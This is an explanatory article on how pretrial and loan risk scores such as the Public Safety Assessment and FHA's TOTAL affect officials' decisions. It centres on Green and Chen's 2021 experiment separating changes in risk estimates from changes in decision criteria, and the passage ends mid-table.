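# How Risk Scores Change What People Weigh in Pretrial and Loan Decisions

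## Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

A risk assessment tool is a statistical model that estimates the chance of a specified bad outcome for one person and shows the estimate to a human decision-maker as a number or category, called a risk score. American judges see risk scores when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and some also see them at sentencing. Public agencies use them to decide where to send lead-poisoning inspectors and to identify children who may need protection from abuse. Lenders use them to judge whether an applicant will repay. In the public settings, an official normally makes the final decision.

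Pretrial and loan decisions require a forecast of how likely a defendant is to miss court or a borrower is to default. They also require a judgment about what to do given that likelihood, which depends on how much a missed hearing matters compared with weeks in jail, or a bad debt compared with leaving a family's roof unrepaired. Governments adopt risk scores to improve the forecast, and commonly assume that the judgment stays the same. Green and Chen (2021) tested that assumption in an online experiment with 2,140 laypeople, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Their results suggest that seeing a score changes the judgment too.

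### From a record to a score

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide, and many counties in other states use it too. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts to use the tool, traces it to the philanthropy Arnold Ventures in its guide *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Arnold Ventures researchers searched about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions for the facts that best predicted trouble after release. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine that the tool uses: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any charge already pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence of incarceration. The tool uses different subsets of the nine to produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court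 and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, report that the developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression (a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several facts) and then rounded them to whole numbers. Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for a non-violent offence while an earlier charge is still pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, has never served two weeks in jail, and missed one hearing last year. Under the *PSA Scoring Grids* from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), his score for missing court includes 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. The total of 4 converts to a 4 on the six-step scale. His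 score for a new arrest includes 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, and 1 each for the conviction and the missed hearing. The total of 7 converts to a 5. He has 2 points towards the violence flag, which requires 4.

The judge sees a 4, a 5 and no flag, none of which is a probability. To find out what a 4 means, somebody has to follow released defendants and count how many appear in court. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) did this for 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*. Of the defendants who scored 1 for missing court, 90.0% appeared, compared with 63.3% of those who scored 4 and 48.5% of those who scored 6. A 4 therefore went with a chance of about 37% of failing to appear. The count covers only cases in which the defendant was released before trial, often under supervision. Overall appearance rates in the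 two districts also differed by almost 14 percentage points, so a 4 could well mean a different risk in another county.

The usual measure of how well such a score predicts is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who had the bad outcome above a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Severson and colleagues found 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new criminal activity and 0.584 for the violence flag, which is not far from chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a systematic review that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial tools. These tools predict better than chance, but a court that relies on them will still be wrong about many people.

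Loan scoring works the same way with different inputs. Since 2004, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), an American agency that insures lenders against default on the mortgages it approves, has run nearly all applications through a model named TOTAL, which uses facts about an applicant's credit and proposed mortgage to predict repayment. In *The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm*, Hoffberg and Reeder count nearly 5.8 million approved loans with a long enough history to check, of which about 7.8% had bad outcomes. The lowest-scoring tenth of all these loans accounted for 16% of the bad outcomes under the model's first version and 30% under its second. TOTAL sorts applications into two classes, so lenders do not have to interpret a number. According to *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which includes the FHA, "Accept" normally means that the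 FHA will insure the loan without manual review, and "Refer" sends the file to a human underwriter. HUD forbids lenders to accept or deny a mortgage based on the classification alone.

The PSA comes with no recommendation to release or detain. Each jurisdiction writes its own table, a Release Conditions Matrix, that matches scores to conditions of release, and Severson and colleagues note that identical scores can lead to different conditions in different places. TOTAL, by contrast, has a cut-off built into its output, which the agency sets. GAO's *Mortgage Financing*, a 2006 report by the audit office of the US Congress, urged the department to explore using TOTAL and its credit data to help adjust the cut points.

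Green and Chen built two tools that estimate risk without suggesting a decision. They trained one on 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released, and the other on 45,218 home-improvement loans from the online lender Lending Club. Both use gradient boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The pretrial model uses five facts about the defendant and leaves out race. The loan model uses seven, including income, the interest rate and a credit score, which is itself a risk score. FICO, whose scores most American lenders use, bases 35% of a score on payment history and 30% on amounts owed. Both tools show risk as a probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. Their AUCs, 0.67 and 0.69, are similar to those of tools that courts and lenders already use.

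### What the decisions have to balance

A pretrial judge wants defendants to return for trial and commit no crimes in the meantime, and detention serves both aims. But the law presumes these defendants innocent, and detention takes away their liberty. APPR quotes the US Supreme Court's holding that detention before trial is "the carefully limited exception". Jail also harms people whether or not they are guilty. Green and Chen list longer prison sentences, sexual abuse and poorer job prospects among the outcomes that researchers associate with pretrial detention, besides the hardship for families and the difficulty of preparing a defence from a cell.

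Government lending involves a similar trade-off. A public programme loses money when borrowers default, and it could cut its losses by turning away the poorest applicants. But the American government offers home-improvement loans specifically to low-income people who cannot get affordable credit from a bank. Approving them promotes equity, local economic development and neighbourhood stability, so a programme that only avoided defaults would fail at its purpose. The FHA must likewise balance keeping its insurance fund adequately capitalised with widening access to credit for underserved groups.

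Hoffberg and Reeder, who work on the scorecard, write that its developers have "squared the circle" by serving both aims. A better model can do that up to a point, because it finds safe borrowers whom a cruder one would have refused, but someone must still choose how much default to accept in exchange for more lending. The developers made such a choice when they kept economic conditions out of an applicant's score. Unemployment affects repayment. In Hoffberg and Reeder's analysis, each extra point on the peak unemployment rate cuts the odds of a good outcome by about 10%. But including economic conditions would tighten credit in a recession, when the FHA most wants to lend, so the developers gave up some predictive information to serve that policy goal. Forecasting risk and deciding what to do about it are separate tasks, but the people who build a forecasting tool sometimes make some of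 the decisions in advance.

### A threshold for detention

Perceived risk is the decision-maker's estimate of the chance of the bad outcome, with or without a score. It may differ from the score because a judge also draws on things the tool doesn't record, such as signs of remorse, and on things that shouldn't count, such as her own fatigue. The decision criterion is the rule a person uses to turn perceived risk and all other considerations into a decision.

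The simplest criterion is to choose the option with less expected harm. Let p be the perceived risk, H the harm if a released person offends or absconds, and C the harm from detention, with H and C in the same arbitrary units. Release causes harm p × H on average, and detention always causes harm C. A judge using this criterion detains if p × H exceeds C, or equivalently if p exceeds her threshold, C/H. For a loan officer, H is the loss from a default and C is the good that a rejected loan would have done.

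Judges presumably don't make this calculation on the bench. Courts can also impose bail or electronic monitoring, H is far larger for a violent crime than for a missed hearing, and C is larger for a defendant with a job and small children. The formula is still useful because a decision combines an estimate of the risk with a judgment of how large H and C are, and the formula separates the two.

Suppose that C is 40 and H is 100, so the threshold is 40%. Without a risk score, a judge estimates a defendant's risk at 45% and detains him. A score lowers her estimate to 35%, so she should release him. But suppose that seeing the score also leads her to give more weight to the possible harm, raising H to 133. The threshold falls to 30%, and she still detains him.

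| | Perceived risk | H | Average harm from release | C | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 45% | 100 | 45 | 40 | 40% | Detain |
| Score changes the estimate only | 35% | 100 | 35 | 40 | 40% | Release |
| Score changes the estimate and H | 35% | 133 | about 47 | 40 | 30% | Detain |

The judge detains the defendant in both the top and bottom rows, so an observer who compares only those rows may miss the score's two opposing effects. The drop in her estimate from 45% to 35% would by itself have freed the defendant. This is a prediction effect, a change in decisions that comes only from a change in perceived risk. The drop in her threshold led her to detain him anyway. This is a criterion effect, a change in decisions at the same perceived risk, caused by seeing the score. By her original valuation, she now accepts a loss of 40 to avoid an average harm of 35.

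It is also hard to say what has changed in her mind, because a fall in C from 40 to 30, with H still at 100, would give the same 30% threshold. She may fear crime more or think less about what jail does to people, and her decisions would look the same either way.

A criterion effect changes decisions only for people whose estimated risk falls between the old threshold and the new one, but there can be many of them. The New Mexico figures give a rough idea of how many. A judge who cared only about court appearance and used the observed rates as her estimates would, at a threshold of 40%, detain everyone with a score of 5 or 6, which is 1,714 of 10,871 defendants. At 30% she would also detain everyone with a 4, another 1,200 people, increasing her detentions by 70%. The thresholds are invented and real judges consider more than court appearance, but a modest change in how judges weigh risk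 can matter more than a lot of fine-tuning of the model.

### The argument for showing the score

The case for giving officials these tools runs in three steps:

1. Seeing a risk score makes an official's estimate of risk more accurate.
2. Seeing the score leaves the official's decision criterion as it was.
3. So seeing the score makes the official's decisions better.

If the first two claims hold, anyone who accepts the criterion that officials already apply has strong reason to accept the conclusion. With C and H fixed, a better estimate moves more people to the correct side of the threshold than to the wrong side, and the average cost of the decisions falls.

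The claim about accuracy has fair support. Green and Chen cite several experiments in which algorithmic advice improved people's predictions, though people tend to depart from the advice in the wrong cases and their responses to it show racial bias. The dispute is over the second step, the claim that the decision criterion stays fixed. In 2021, Green and Chen found this claim in policy documents and court rulings but found no rigorous test of it. More than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations had already warned that the tools' emphasis on risk would lead judges to treat defendants more harshly.

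Defenders of the tools usually answer such worries by pointing to discretion. APPR stresses that the PSA does not replace the judge's judgment, and FHA lenders may not decide on the classification alone. These rules sensibly guard against handing the decision to a machine, but they don't address the possibility in the bottom row of the table, where the judge uses her discretion freely but the score has changed how she uses it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That finding does little to settle whether judges' discretion has shifted. Judges may be ignoring the scores, or the scores may have changed both how they estimate risk and how they decide what to do about it, with the changes partly cancelling out.

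### Neighbouring ideas

The criterion effect is easy to confuse with several better-known ideas. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's output uncritically, and algorithm aversion is the habit of discounting advice that deserves more weight. When the output is an estimate, both concern p. If a judge's own estimate is 45% and the tool's is 30%, giving the tool two-thirds of the weight brings her to 35%. With automation bias she moves to 30%, and with strong algorithm aversion she stays near 45%. In each case she may still detain at the same threshold, so neither habit implies a criterion effect.

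Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it are harder to separate when a tool recommends an action. An underwriter who rejects every file marked "Refer" is following the tool uncritically, but he has also, in effect, replaced his own criterion with the agency's cut-off. A tool that shows a number without recommending an action gives a cleaner test, which is one advantage of the two tools Green and Chen built.

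Risk aversion is the easiest of these terms to misread. For an economist it means a dislike of uncertain payoffs. A risk-averse person may accept a certain loss of 40 to avoid a 35% chance of losing 100, though the gamble loses only 35 on average. This dislike could give a judge a low threshold for detention, but a judge without it who thinks crime is very harmful would also have a low threshold. Green and Chen use the term for a greater readiness to detain or reject at every level of perceived risk, whatever the cause. They distinguish it from risk sensitivity, which is how steeply the chance of detention or rejection rises with perceived risk.

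Suppose that without a score, officials detain 20% of the defendants they see as a 20% risk, 50% of those they see as a 50% risk, and 80% of those they see as an 80% risk. If a score makes officials more risk-averse, they detain more defendants at every level of perceived risk, say 30%, 60% and 90%. If it makes them more risk-sensitive, they detain fewer of the defendants they see as low-risk and more of those they see as high-risk, say 5%, 50% and 95%.

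Raising the curve and steepening it have different consequences. A hypothetical court has 100 defendants, 80 with a perceived risk of 20% and 20 with a perceived risk of 80%. It detains 32 of them under the original curve, 42 under the raised curve and 23 under the steeper one. If the proportions are reversed, the original curve gives 68 detentions and the steeper one gives 77. A steeper curve can therefore reduce detentions in one court and increase them in another. If the two sets of defendants are two racial groups before the same judge, the gap between their detention rates widens from 36 percentage points to 54. In the 2021 experiment, the curve steepened for pretrial decisions and rose for loans.

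If C and H were the same in every case, the formula would give a single threshold, with nobody detained below it and everybody detained above it. Detention rates instead rise gradually with perceived risk because C and H vary by case and by judge. For example, C is higher for a defendant who would lose his job if detained, so some judges will release him at a risk level at which they would detain someone else. A steeper rise can therefore mean that judges are deciding more cases on perceived risk and fewer on the defendant's particular circumstances.

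### Who may move the threshold

A changed criterion is not necessarily a worse one. Whether released defendants come to court can show that estimates of their risk were wrong, but no later event can show in the same way that 40% was the wrong threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly call the choice of cut-offs that sort people into high and low risk a normative matter rather than an empirical one. If a state's law, read fairly, implies detention above 30%, the judge in the example was too lenient at 40%, and the score that lowered her threshold brought her into line with the law. If the law instead treats jail before trial as a rare exception, the same change moved her further from it.

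Green and Chen argue that a systematic change in how officials balance risk against other values amounts to a change in public policy, and that it escapes democratic deliberation when it arrives as a by-product of software. Nobody voted on the old thresholds either, which varied from judge to judge, and a judge may lawfully change her mind. This weakens any claim that the criterion used before the tool deserves special respect. But judges differ in many directions, and lawyers and appeal courts are used to dealing with those differences. A tool that moves every judge who uses it the same way is closer to an amendment of the rules. A legislature that wanted defendants held at a 30% risk instead of 40% could write that into a statute, where defence lawyers could read it and argue against it.

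## How an experiment can separate a new estimate from a new criterion

To tell a criterion effect from a prediction effect, a researcher needs to know how risky each person seemed to the decision-maker. Courts and lenders don't record this, nor did the earliest experiments, so either effect could explain their results.

### Two sentencing experiments

In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Starr (2014) doubted that a risk score merely replaces a judge's rough guess about reoffending with a better one. She argued that judges know crime is hard to predict, so many may discount their own guesses and could give more weight to a number presented as science.

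Starr tested this by asking 83 criminal law students to sentence two fictional thieves. Each had stolen jewellery worth $100,000 and had one earlier conviction, for underage drinking. Robert, a married executive with a college degree, had taken the pieces from his own company's shops and left fakes in their place. William, who was 21, unemployed and an alcoholic, had noticed an open display case and grabbed what he could. The students could choose any sentence from 0 to 20 years, and Starr didn't tell them which aims of punishment to put first. About half also read a short paragraph with scores from an invented tool, which rated Robert "low risk" and William "moderate-to-high risk".

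| | Longer sentence for Robert | Same sentence | Longer sentence for William |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores (43 students) | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Scores shown (40 students) | 8 | 9 | 23 |

With the scores, William's average sentence was about 0.8 years longer and Robert's about 0.9 years shorter. Starr estimated that the scores lengthened William's sentence relative to Robert's by 1.67 years, a third of the five-year average sentence. She took this as a sign that some students had given reoffending more weight relative to the other aims of punishment, but she called the evidence only suggestive because the study was small and used students.

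Her reading is plausible, but a prediction effect could produce the same sentences. Suppose a student adds one year in prison for every ten percentage points of perceived risk, and without scores sees William as 30 points riskier than Robert. Perceived risk then adds three years to the difference between their sentences. The scores could add another 1.67 years by changing only the student's estimate, widening the perceived gap to about 47 points, or by changing only the criterion, so that the student adds about 1.56 years per ten points. The years that perceived risk adds are the product of the gap and the years added per point, so we can't tell from the sentences alone which one changed.

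The problem remains when the participants are judges instead of students. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose between probation, jail and prison for a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information.

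Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary that quotes the paper at length, reports that the same risk information had opposite effects on the two defendants. It raised the poor defendant's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points, from 45.8% to 61.2%, and lowered the affluent defendant's by about as much, from 59.5% to 44.4%.

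Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make an offender seem less to blame for his crime but more likely to commit another. A file that draws attention to risk may lead judges to treat poverty as a danger sign when they would otherwise have treated it as an excuse, which would be a change in what they weigh. But the researchers also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read identical scores as a sign of much higher risk when the offender was poor, which would be a change in perceived risk. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers deliberately chose a borderline case, because judges have the most freedom there, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom.

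Green and Chen raise the same problem with both experiments, which recorded only what people decided with and without a score.

### Scores do change estimates

Two experiments published in 2019 showed that risk scores change people's estimates, at least among laypeople. Comparing decisions is therefore not enough to show that a score changed the criterion, since a change in estimates could also change decisions.

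In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 participants in June 2018 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested if released. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw a risk score. Both groups' defendants came from the same set of 500, so each defendant received about 14 estimates from each group.

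This allowed the researchers to measure the score's influence on the estimate for each defendant:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate from people who didn't see the score, t is the average from people who did, and r is the score itself. If c is 45%, r is 30% and t is 35%, the influence is 10/15, or two-thirds. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. Green and Chen left out 112 defendants for whom r and c were less than five percentage points apart, because dividing by such a small difference gives unreliable results.

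When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, its upward influence on those estimates was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to deviate from the score towards higher risk when the defendant was Black. Even when participants saw the score, their estimates were less accurate than the score alone.

These findings also mean that a researcher can't treat the score as the perceived risk of anyone who has seen it. People move part of the way towards a score, and how far they move varies from case to case. To find out how risky a defendant looked to people who saw his score, the researcher has to ask people who saw it.

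Green and Chen also cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), as evidence that scores influence predictions.

### Why nobody did both tasks

The obvious way to learn how much risk people perceive when they make a decision is to ask each person for both an estimate and a decision. *What's Risk Got to Do with It*, an experiment on the confinement of juvenile offenders, followed this logic with judges and probation officers. Its designers expected estimates of reoffending to explain how a risk label affects the decision to confine a young person. Testing this normally requires both answers from the same participant.

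Green and Chen accept that asking participants for both a risk estimate and a decision would measure perceived risk most accurately, but they rejected this for the 2021 experiment because asking for the estimate would affect the decision. A score may change people's criterion by drawing their attention to risk, and typing "40%" next to a defendant's name would also draw attention to risk, even without a score. The group without a score would then get part of the treatment, and the comparison could miss an effect that exists outside the experiment.

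Asking for the estimate after the decision would help only with the first case, because by the second the participant would expect the question. Giving each person a single case would avoid this, but the 2021 experiment collected roughly 48,000 decisions and would have needed that many participants. People might also adjust their estimate to justify the decision they had just made.

Green and Chen asked one group of people only for decisions and another only for estimates, using the same cases for both.

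### The 2021 experiment

Green and Chen recruited 2,685 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk over two weeks in May 2020. They analysed the 2,140 who finished and passed the quality checks, which included questions about the instructions and two attention tests. Most participants were male, white and college graduates.

The pandemic had just begun and might have changed who took such jobs or how they thought about risk. To check, Green and Chen repeated a trial they had run with 240 people in December 2019, this time with 250 people, just before the main experiment. Across the same 100 defendants, the average estimates from the two trials had a correlation of 0.94, and the detention rates had a correlation of 0.97.

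The main experiment split people three times at random. Half went to the pretrial setting and half to the loan setting, which left 1,040 and 1,100 in the analysis. Within each setting, half saw risk scores and half did not. Finally, three-quarters of each group made yes-or-no decisions about 30 cases, and the remaining quarter made predictions about 40 cases. Each setting therefore had four groups:

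| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders (75%) | How often people detain or reject in each case unaided | How often they do so with the score |
| Predictors (25%) | How risky each case looks unaided | How risky it looks with the score |

Everyone started with a tutorial that described the setting and the main considerations in such decisions, including those unrelated to risk. People who would see scores also learned what the tool predicted, what data it was trained on and how accurate it was. Green and Chen invited them to use its predictions however they liked.

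The cases were a fixed set of 300 real defendants and 300 real loan applicants, drawn from data that was not used to build the tools. Participants saw each case as a short written profile with seven facts. In the loan setting, the tool used the same seven facts. In the pretrial setting, the tool used five of them, and the other two were the defendant's race and gender, which a judge would also see. Participants who were shown a score saw one more line with the tool's estimate, but no advice on what to do.

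To protect defendants' privacy, the researchers chose the 300 only from people whose seven displayed facts matched those of at least two others in the data. They weighted the selection by risk score to keep the sample similar to the full set, but it was still somewhat riskier. Of the sampled defendants, 36.0% had missed court or been arrested again, compared with 29.8% of all released defendants in the data.

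### Paying people for honest estimates

All the defendants had been released and all the loans had been made, so Green and Chen knew how each case had turned out. Every participant received $3, and predictors, but not deciders, could earn up to $1 more for accuracy. Researchers can check a prediction against the outcome, but they can't mark a decision about whether to jail someone who poses a 40% risk as correct or incorrect.

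The bonus used the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a prediction and what happened. In the reversed form that Green and Chen use, higher is better:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. For a defendant who came to court and stayed out of trouble, a prediction of 0% earns 1, a prediction of 50% earns 0.75 and a prediction of 100% earns 0.

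The experiment needed participants' real estimates of risk, and squaring the gap makes honest reporting the best way to earn the bonus of at most a dollar. Suppose a participant believes that a defendant has a 30% chance of absconding. Her expected reward is 0.79 if she reports 30%, 0.75 if she reports 50%, and 0.70 if she reports 0%. If the bonus were based on the plain gap, without squaring, she would earn 0.70 on average by reporting 0% and only 0.58 by reporting her true belief, so she would do better to exaggerate her certainty.

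### Standing in for the deciders' estimates

Each case received about 18 predictions from people who saw the score and about 18 from people who did not. Green and Chen averaged each set and used the averages as the perceived risk behind the decisions. Suppose predictors put a defendant's risk at 45% on average without the score and 35% with it. Green and Chen would then treat everyone who decided his case without the score as perceiving a 45% risk, and everyone who decided it with the score as perceiving a 35% risk.

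The averages describe groups, and perhaps no individual decider held the average estimate. Predictions about the same case typically had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and their average had a standard error of about five. The method assumes that deciders, if asked, would have given much the same estimates on average as the predictors who saw the same information.

### Two coefficients for two kinds of change

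With a perceived risk attached to every decision, the researchers could compare decisions at equal perceived risk. They fitted a logistic regression to the decisions in each setting:

log-odds of a negative decision = b0 + b1 × R + b2 × S + b3 × (R × S) + adjustments

R is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, so a 40% risk is 4. S is 1 if the decider saw the score and 0 if not. The odds of detention are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Detention rates of 20%, 50% and 80% correspond to odds of 0.25, 1 and 4, and to log-odds of about −1.39, 0 and 1.39. These log-odds are evenly spaced, so a straight line can describe them.

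For people who saw no score, S is 0 and the formula reduces to b0 + b1 × R. This line is their decision criterion, and it gives the chance of detention at each level of perceived risk. For the officials in the earlier example, whose detention rates matched perceived risk at 20%, 50% and 80%, b0 is −2.31 and b1 is 0.46. For people who saw the score, the line starts at b0 + b2 and has a slope of b1 + b3.

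If the score has only a prediction effect, b2 and b3 are both zero. A defendant who looks like a 40% risk then has the same chance of detention whether that impression came from reading his profile or from a tool. A criterion effect would show up in one or both of them:

- A positive b2 with b3 at zero signals risk aversion. The line moves up by the same amount everywhere. If b2 is 0.5, the officials' detention rates of 20%, 50% and 80% become 29%, 62% and 87%.
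- A positive b3 signals risk sensitivity, because the line becomes steeper. If b3 is 0.52 and b2 is −2.60, the same three rates become 5%, 50% and 95%.

The coefficient b2 measures the score's effect on a defendant with a perceived risk of zero. It is negative in the steeper case because the steeper line starts lower, which doesn't mean the score makes decisions more lenient overall. The old and new lines cross at R = −b2/b3, which here is 5, or a perceived risk of 50%. Below that point the score makes detention less likely, and above it more likely, so b2 and b3 have to be interpreted together.

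The model adjusts for each participant, each case and each position in the sequence of 30 decisions, because the decisions aren't independent. Each participant made 30 of them, many participants judged the same defendant, and people may change as they go along. In the pretrial setting, a participant one standard deviation harsher than average had about 2.8 times the average participant's odds of detaining the same defendant. Without the adjustments, the strictness of a few participants could look like an effect of the score. Green and Chen used Bayesian methods to fit the model, and report that conventional methods gave almost identical results.

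### Simulating the outcome that nobody observed

The regression can show that the criterion changed, but it can't show how many people the change affected. For that, Green and Chen needed to compare what happened with what would have happened if the score had improved estimates and left the criterion alone. They set out four scenarios:

| | Criterion unchanged | Criterion changed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates unchanged | Scenario 1: no score | Scenario 2: the score changes only the criterion |
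| Estimates changed | Scenario 3: the score changes only the estimates | Scenario 4: the score changes both |

Participants without scores showed what happens in Scenario 1. Green and Chen set Scenario 2 aside as implausible because earlier experiments had shown that scores affect predictions. Supporters of risk assessment tools assume Scenario 3, while Green and Chen expected Scenario 4. If Green and Chen were right, all the participants who saw scores were in Scenario 4, so nobody in the experiment was in Scenario 3.

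The researchers fitted two statistical models. The first predicted participants' risk estimates from the facts of a case, with and without the score. The second predicted their decisions from perceived risk and the facts of the case, again with and without the score. To simulate Scenario 3, the researchers fed the risk estimates made by participants who had seen a score into the decision model for participants who had not.

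Suppose the officials in the example above estimate a defendant's risk at 50% without a score and 40% with one, and that seeing the score also makes them more risk-averse, with b2 at 0.5. Without the score, his chance of detention is 50%. The lower estimate alone would reduce it to 39%, but the new criterion raises it to 51%.

The result also depends on which estimates the researcher holds fixed. Suppose the score had instead made the officials more risk-sensitive, with the steeper line that crosses the old one at 50%. The new criterion would make no difference to this defendant at his original estimate of 50%, but at the revised estimate of 40% it would lower his chance of detention from 39% to 27%. Green and Chen measured the criterion effect at the revised estimates, by comparing Scenario 4 with Scenario 3. This is the natural choice for a policymaker, who wants to know how far a tool's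 effects in practice differ from what its supporters promised.

The simulation covered 4,375 defendants and 4,231 loan applicants whom no participant had seen, drawn from the same data as the experiment's cases. The models estimated each person's probability of being detained or denied a loan in each scenario. The researchers ran 1,000 trials, randomly drawing a decision for each person from those probabilities, and compared detention and rejection rates across scenarios.

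They checked the models by removing one of the 300 cases at a time, refitting the models on the other 299 and predicting the missing one. The predictions missed the actual detention rate for a case by about 6 percentage points on average, and the actual rejection rate by about 7. They were too high about as often as too low, so the errors should largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people, but they matter more for any single defendant.

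A change of criterion covers more in the simulation than in the regression. The simulation's decision model includes the facts of the case as well as perceived risk, and the weight on each fact can change when participants see the score. If participants with a score became harsher towards older defendants at the same perceived risk, that would be part of the simulation's criterion effect, though neither b2 nor b3 is designed to measure it.

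The 1,000 trials all use the same fitted models, so the spread between them reflects only random variation in individual decisions. It leaves out the uncertainty in the models themselves, which were fitted to 300 cases per setting. A very small spread therefore does not show that the estimated effect is precise.

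## What changed in the pretrial and loan decisions

People who saw risk scores made more accurate risk estimates in both settings, but their decisions didn't follow those estimates the way supporters of the tools expect. In the pretrial setting, they detained slightly fewer defendants and distinguished more sharply between low-risk and high-risk defendants. In the loan setting, they rated applicants as much less risky than participants without scores did, but rejected about as many.

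The table gives the estimates and decisions that Green and Chen's participants made about the 300 defendants and 300 loan applicants.

| Observed | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, score | Loans, no score | Loans, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Average quality of predictions (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
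| Decisions that matched the outcome | 56.7% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| Detentions or rejections of people with good outcomes, as a share of all decisions | 26.9% | 24.4% | 17.3% | 18.5% |

The last two rows treat a decision as a forecast, so releasing a defendant who then misses court counts as a mistake. Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks for this measure because a judge may have good reasons to release a risky defendant. The measure also rewards leniency. A participant who released every defendant would have matched the outcome about 64% of the time, and one who approved every loan about 85% of the time, which is higher than any group in the table. Green and Chen call the last row a "false positive rate", which normally means the share of people with good outcomes who get a negative decision, but their figures are only consistent with a share of all decisions.

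### How the estimates moved

Without scores, participants put the average defendant's risk at 40.6%, not far above the 36.0% who had missed court or been arrested again. They put the average loan applicant's risk at 38.5%, although only 15.3% had defaulted. The loan tool therefore had a much larger error to correct. It lowered perceived risk for 92.3% of applicants, and the average fell by 14.2 percentage points. The pretrial tool lowered perceived risk for 54.0% of defendants, and the average fell by less than two points.

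Green and Chen also estimated how each fact in a profile affected perceived risk. When participants saw no score, an earlier missed court date added about 28 points to a defendant's perceived risk, far more than any other fact in the profile. When they saw a score, it added about 20. Age made almost no difference to participants without scores, but those with scores saw a 50-year-old as about 5 points less risky than an otherwise identical 20-year-old. In the loan setting, participants with scores gave more weight to the interest rate. Race had no detectable effect on estimates in either pretrial group with the other facts held constant.

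In the experiment, the scores made estimates more accurate, which is the first claim in the case for these tools, but people who saw the scores still did worse than if they had given every case the same sensible number. By the reward formula, they averaged 0.75 for defendants and 0.83 for loan applicants. Entering 40% for every defendant would have earned an average of about 0.77, and entering 20% for every loan applicant about 0.87.

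### Pretrial decisions: a steeper curve

We see a change of criterion when we compare decisions at the same perceived risk. It isn't apparent from the averages, because observed detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1% while perceived risk also fell a little.

With R again standing for perceived risk in units of ten points, Green and Chen's regression gives these lines for pretrial decisions:

- without a score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60 × R
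- with a score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87 × R

The line for participants with a score starts 1.14 lower in log odds and rises 0.27 more for every ten points of perceived risk. Each ten-point increase multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 for these participants and by 1.82 for participants without a score.

For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% (R = 3), the log-odds of detention are −2.74 + 1.80 = −0.94 without a score, which is a 28% chance, and −3.88 + 2.61 = −1.27 with one, which is a 22% chance. At a perceived risk of 60%, the log-odds are 0.86 without a score and 1.34 with one, or chances of 70% and 79%. With perceived risk held equal, the score made participants more lenient towards the first defendant and harsher towards the second.

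The steeper line starts lower and crosses the other at R = 1.14 / 0.27, or about 4.2, which is a perceived risk of roughly 42%. Participants with scores estimated the average defendant's risk at 38.9%, a little below the crossing, which helps explain why the steeper line produced less detention overall.

Observed detention fell more for white defendants, from 38.7% to 35.9%, than for Black defendants, from 47.7% to 45.5%. By those averages, the gap grew from 9.0 to 9.6 points. Green and Chen report a larger increase, from 8.8 to 10.4, and don't explain the difference. The observed gap also combines changes in perceived risk with changes in how much weight people gave it, because the scores had lowered perceived risk by 2.7 points for white defendants and by only 1.0 for Black defendants.

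A steeper curve can widen the gap even if participants treat everyone at the same perceived risk alike. With scores, average perceived risk was 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for Black defendants. The published coefficients give these chances of detention for a defendant at each average:

| Perceived risk | Criterion without a score | Criterion with a score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.7% (white average) | 35.5% | 31.6% | −3.9 points |
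| 40.7% (Black average) | 42.6% | 41.6% | −1.0 point |

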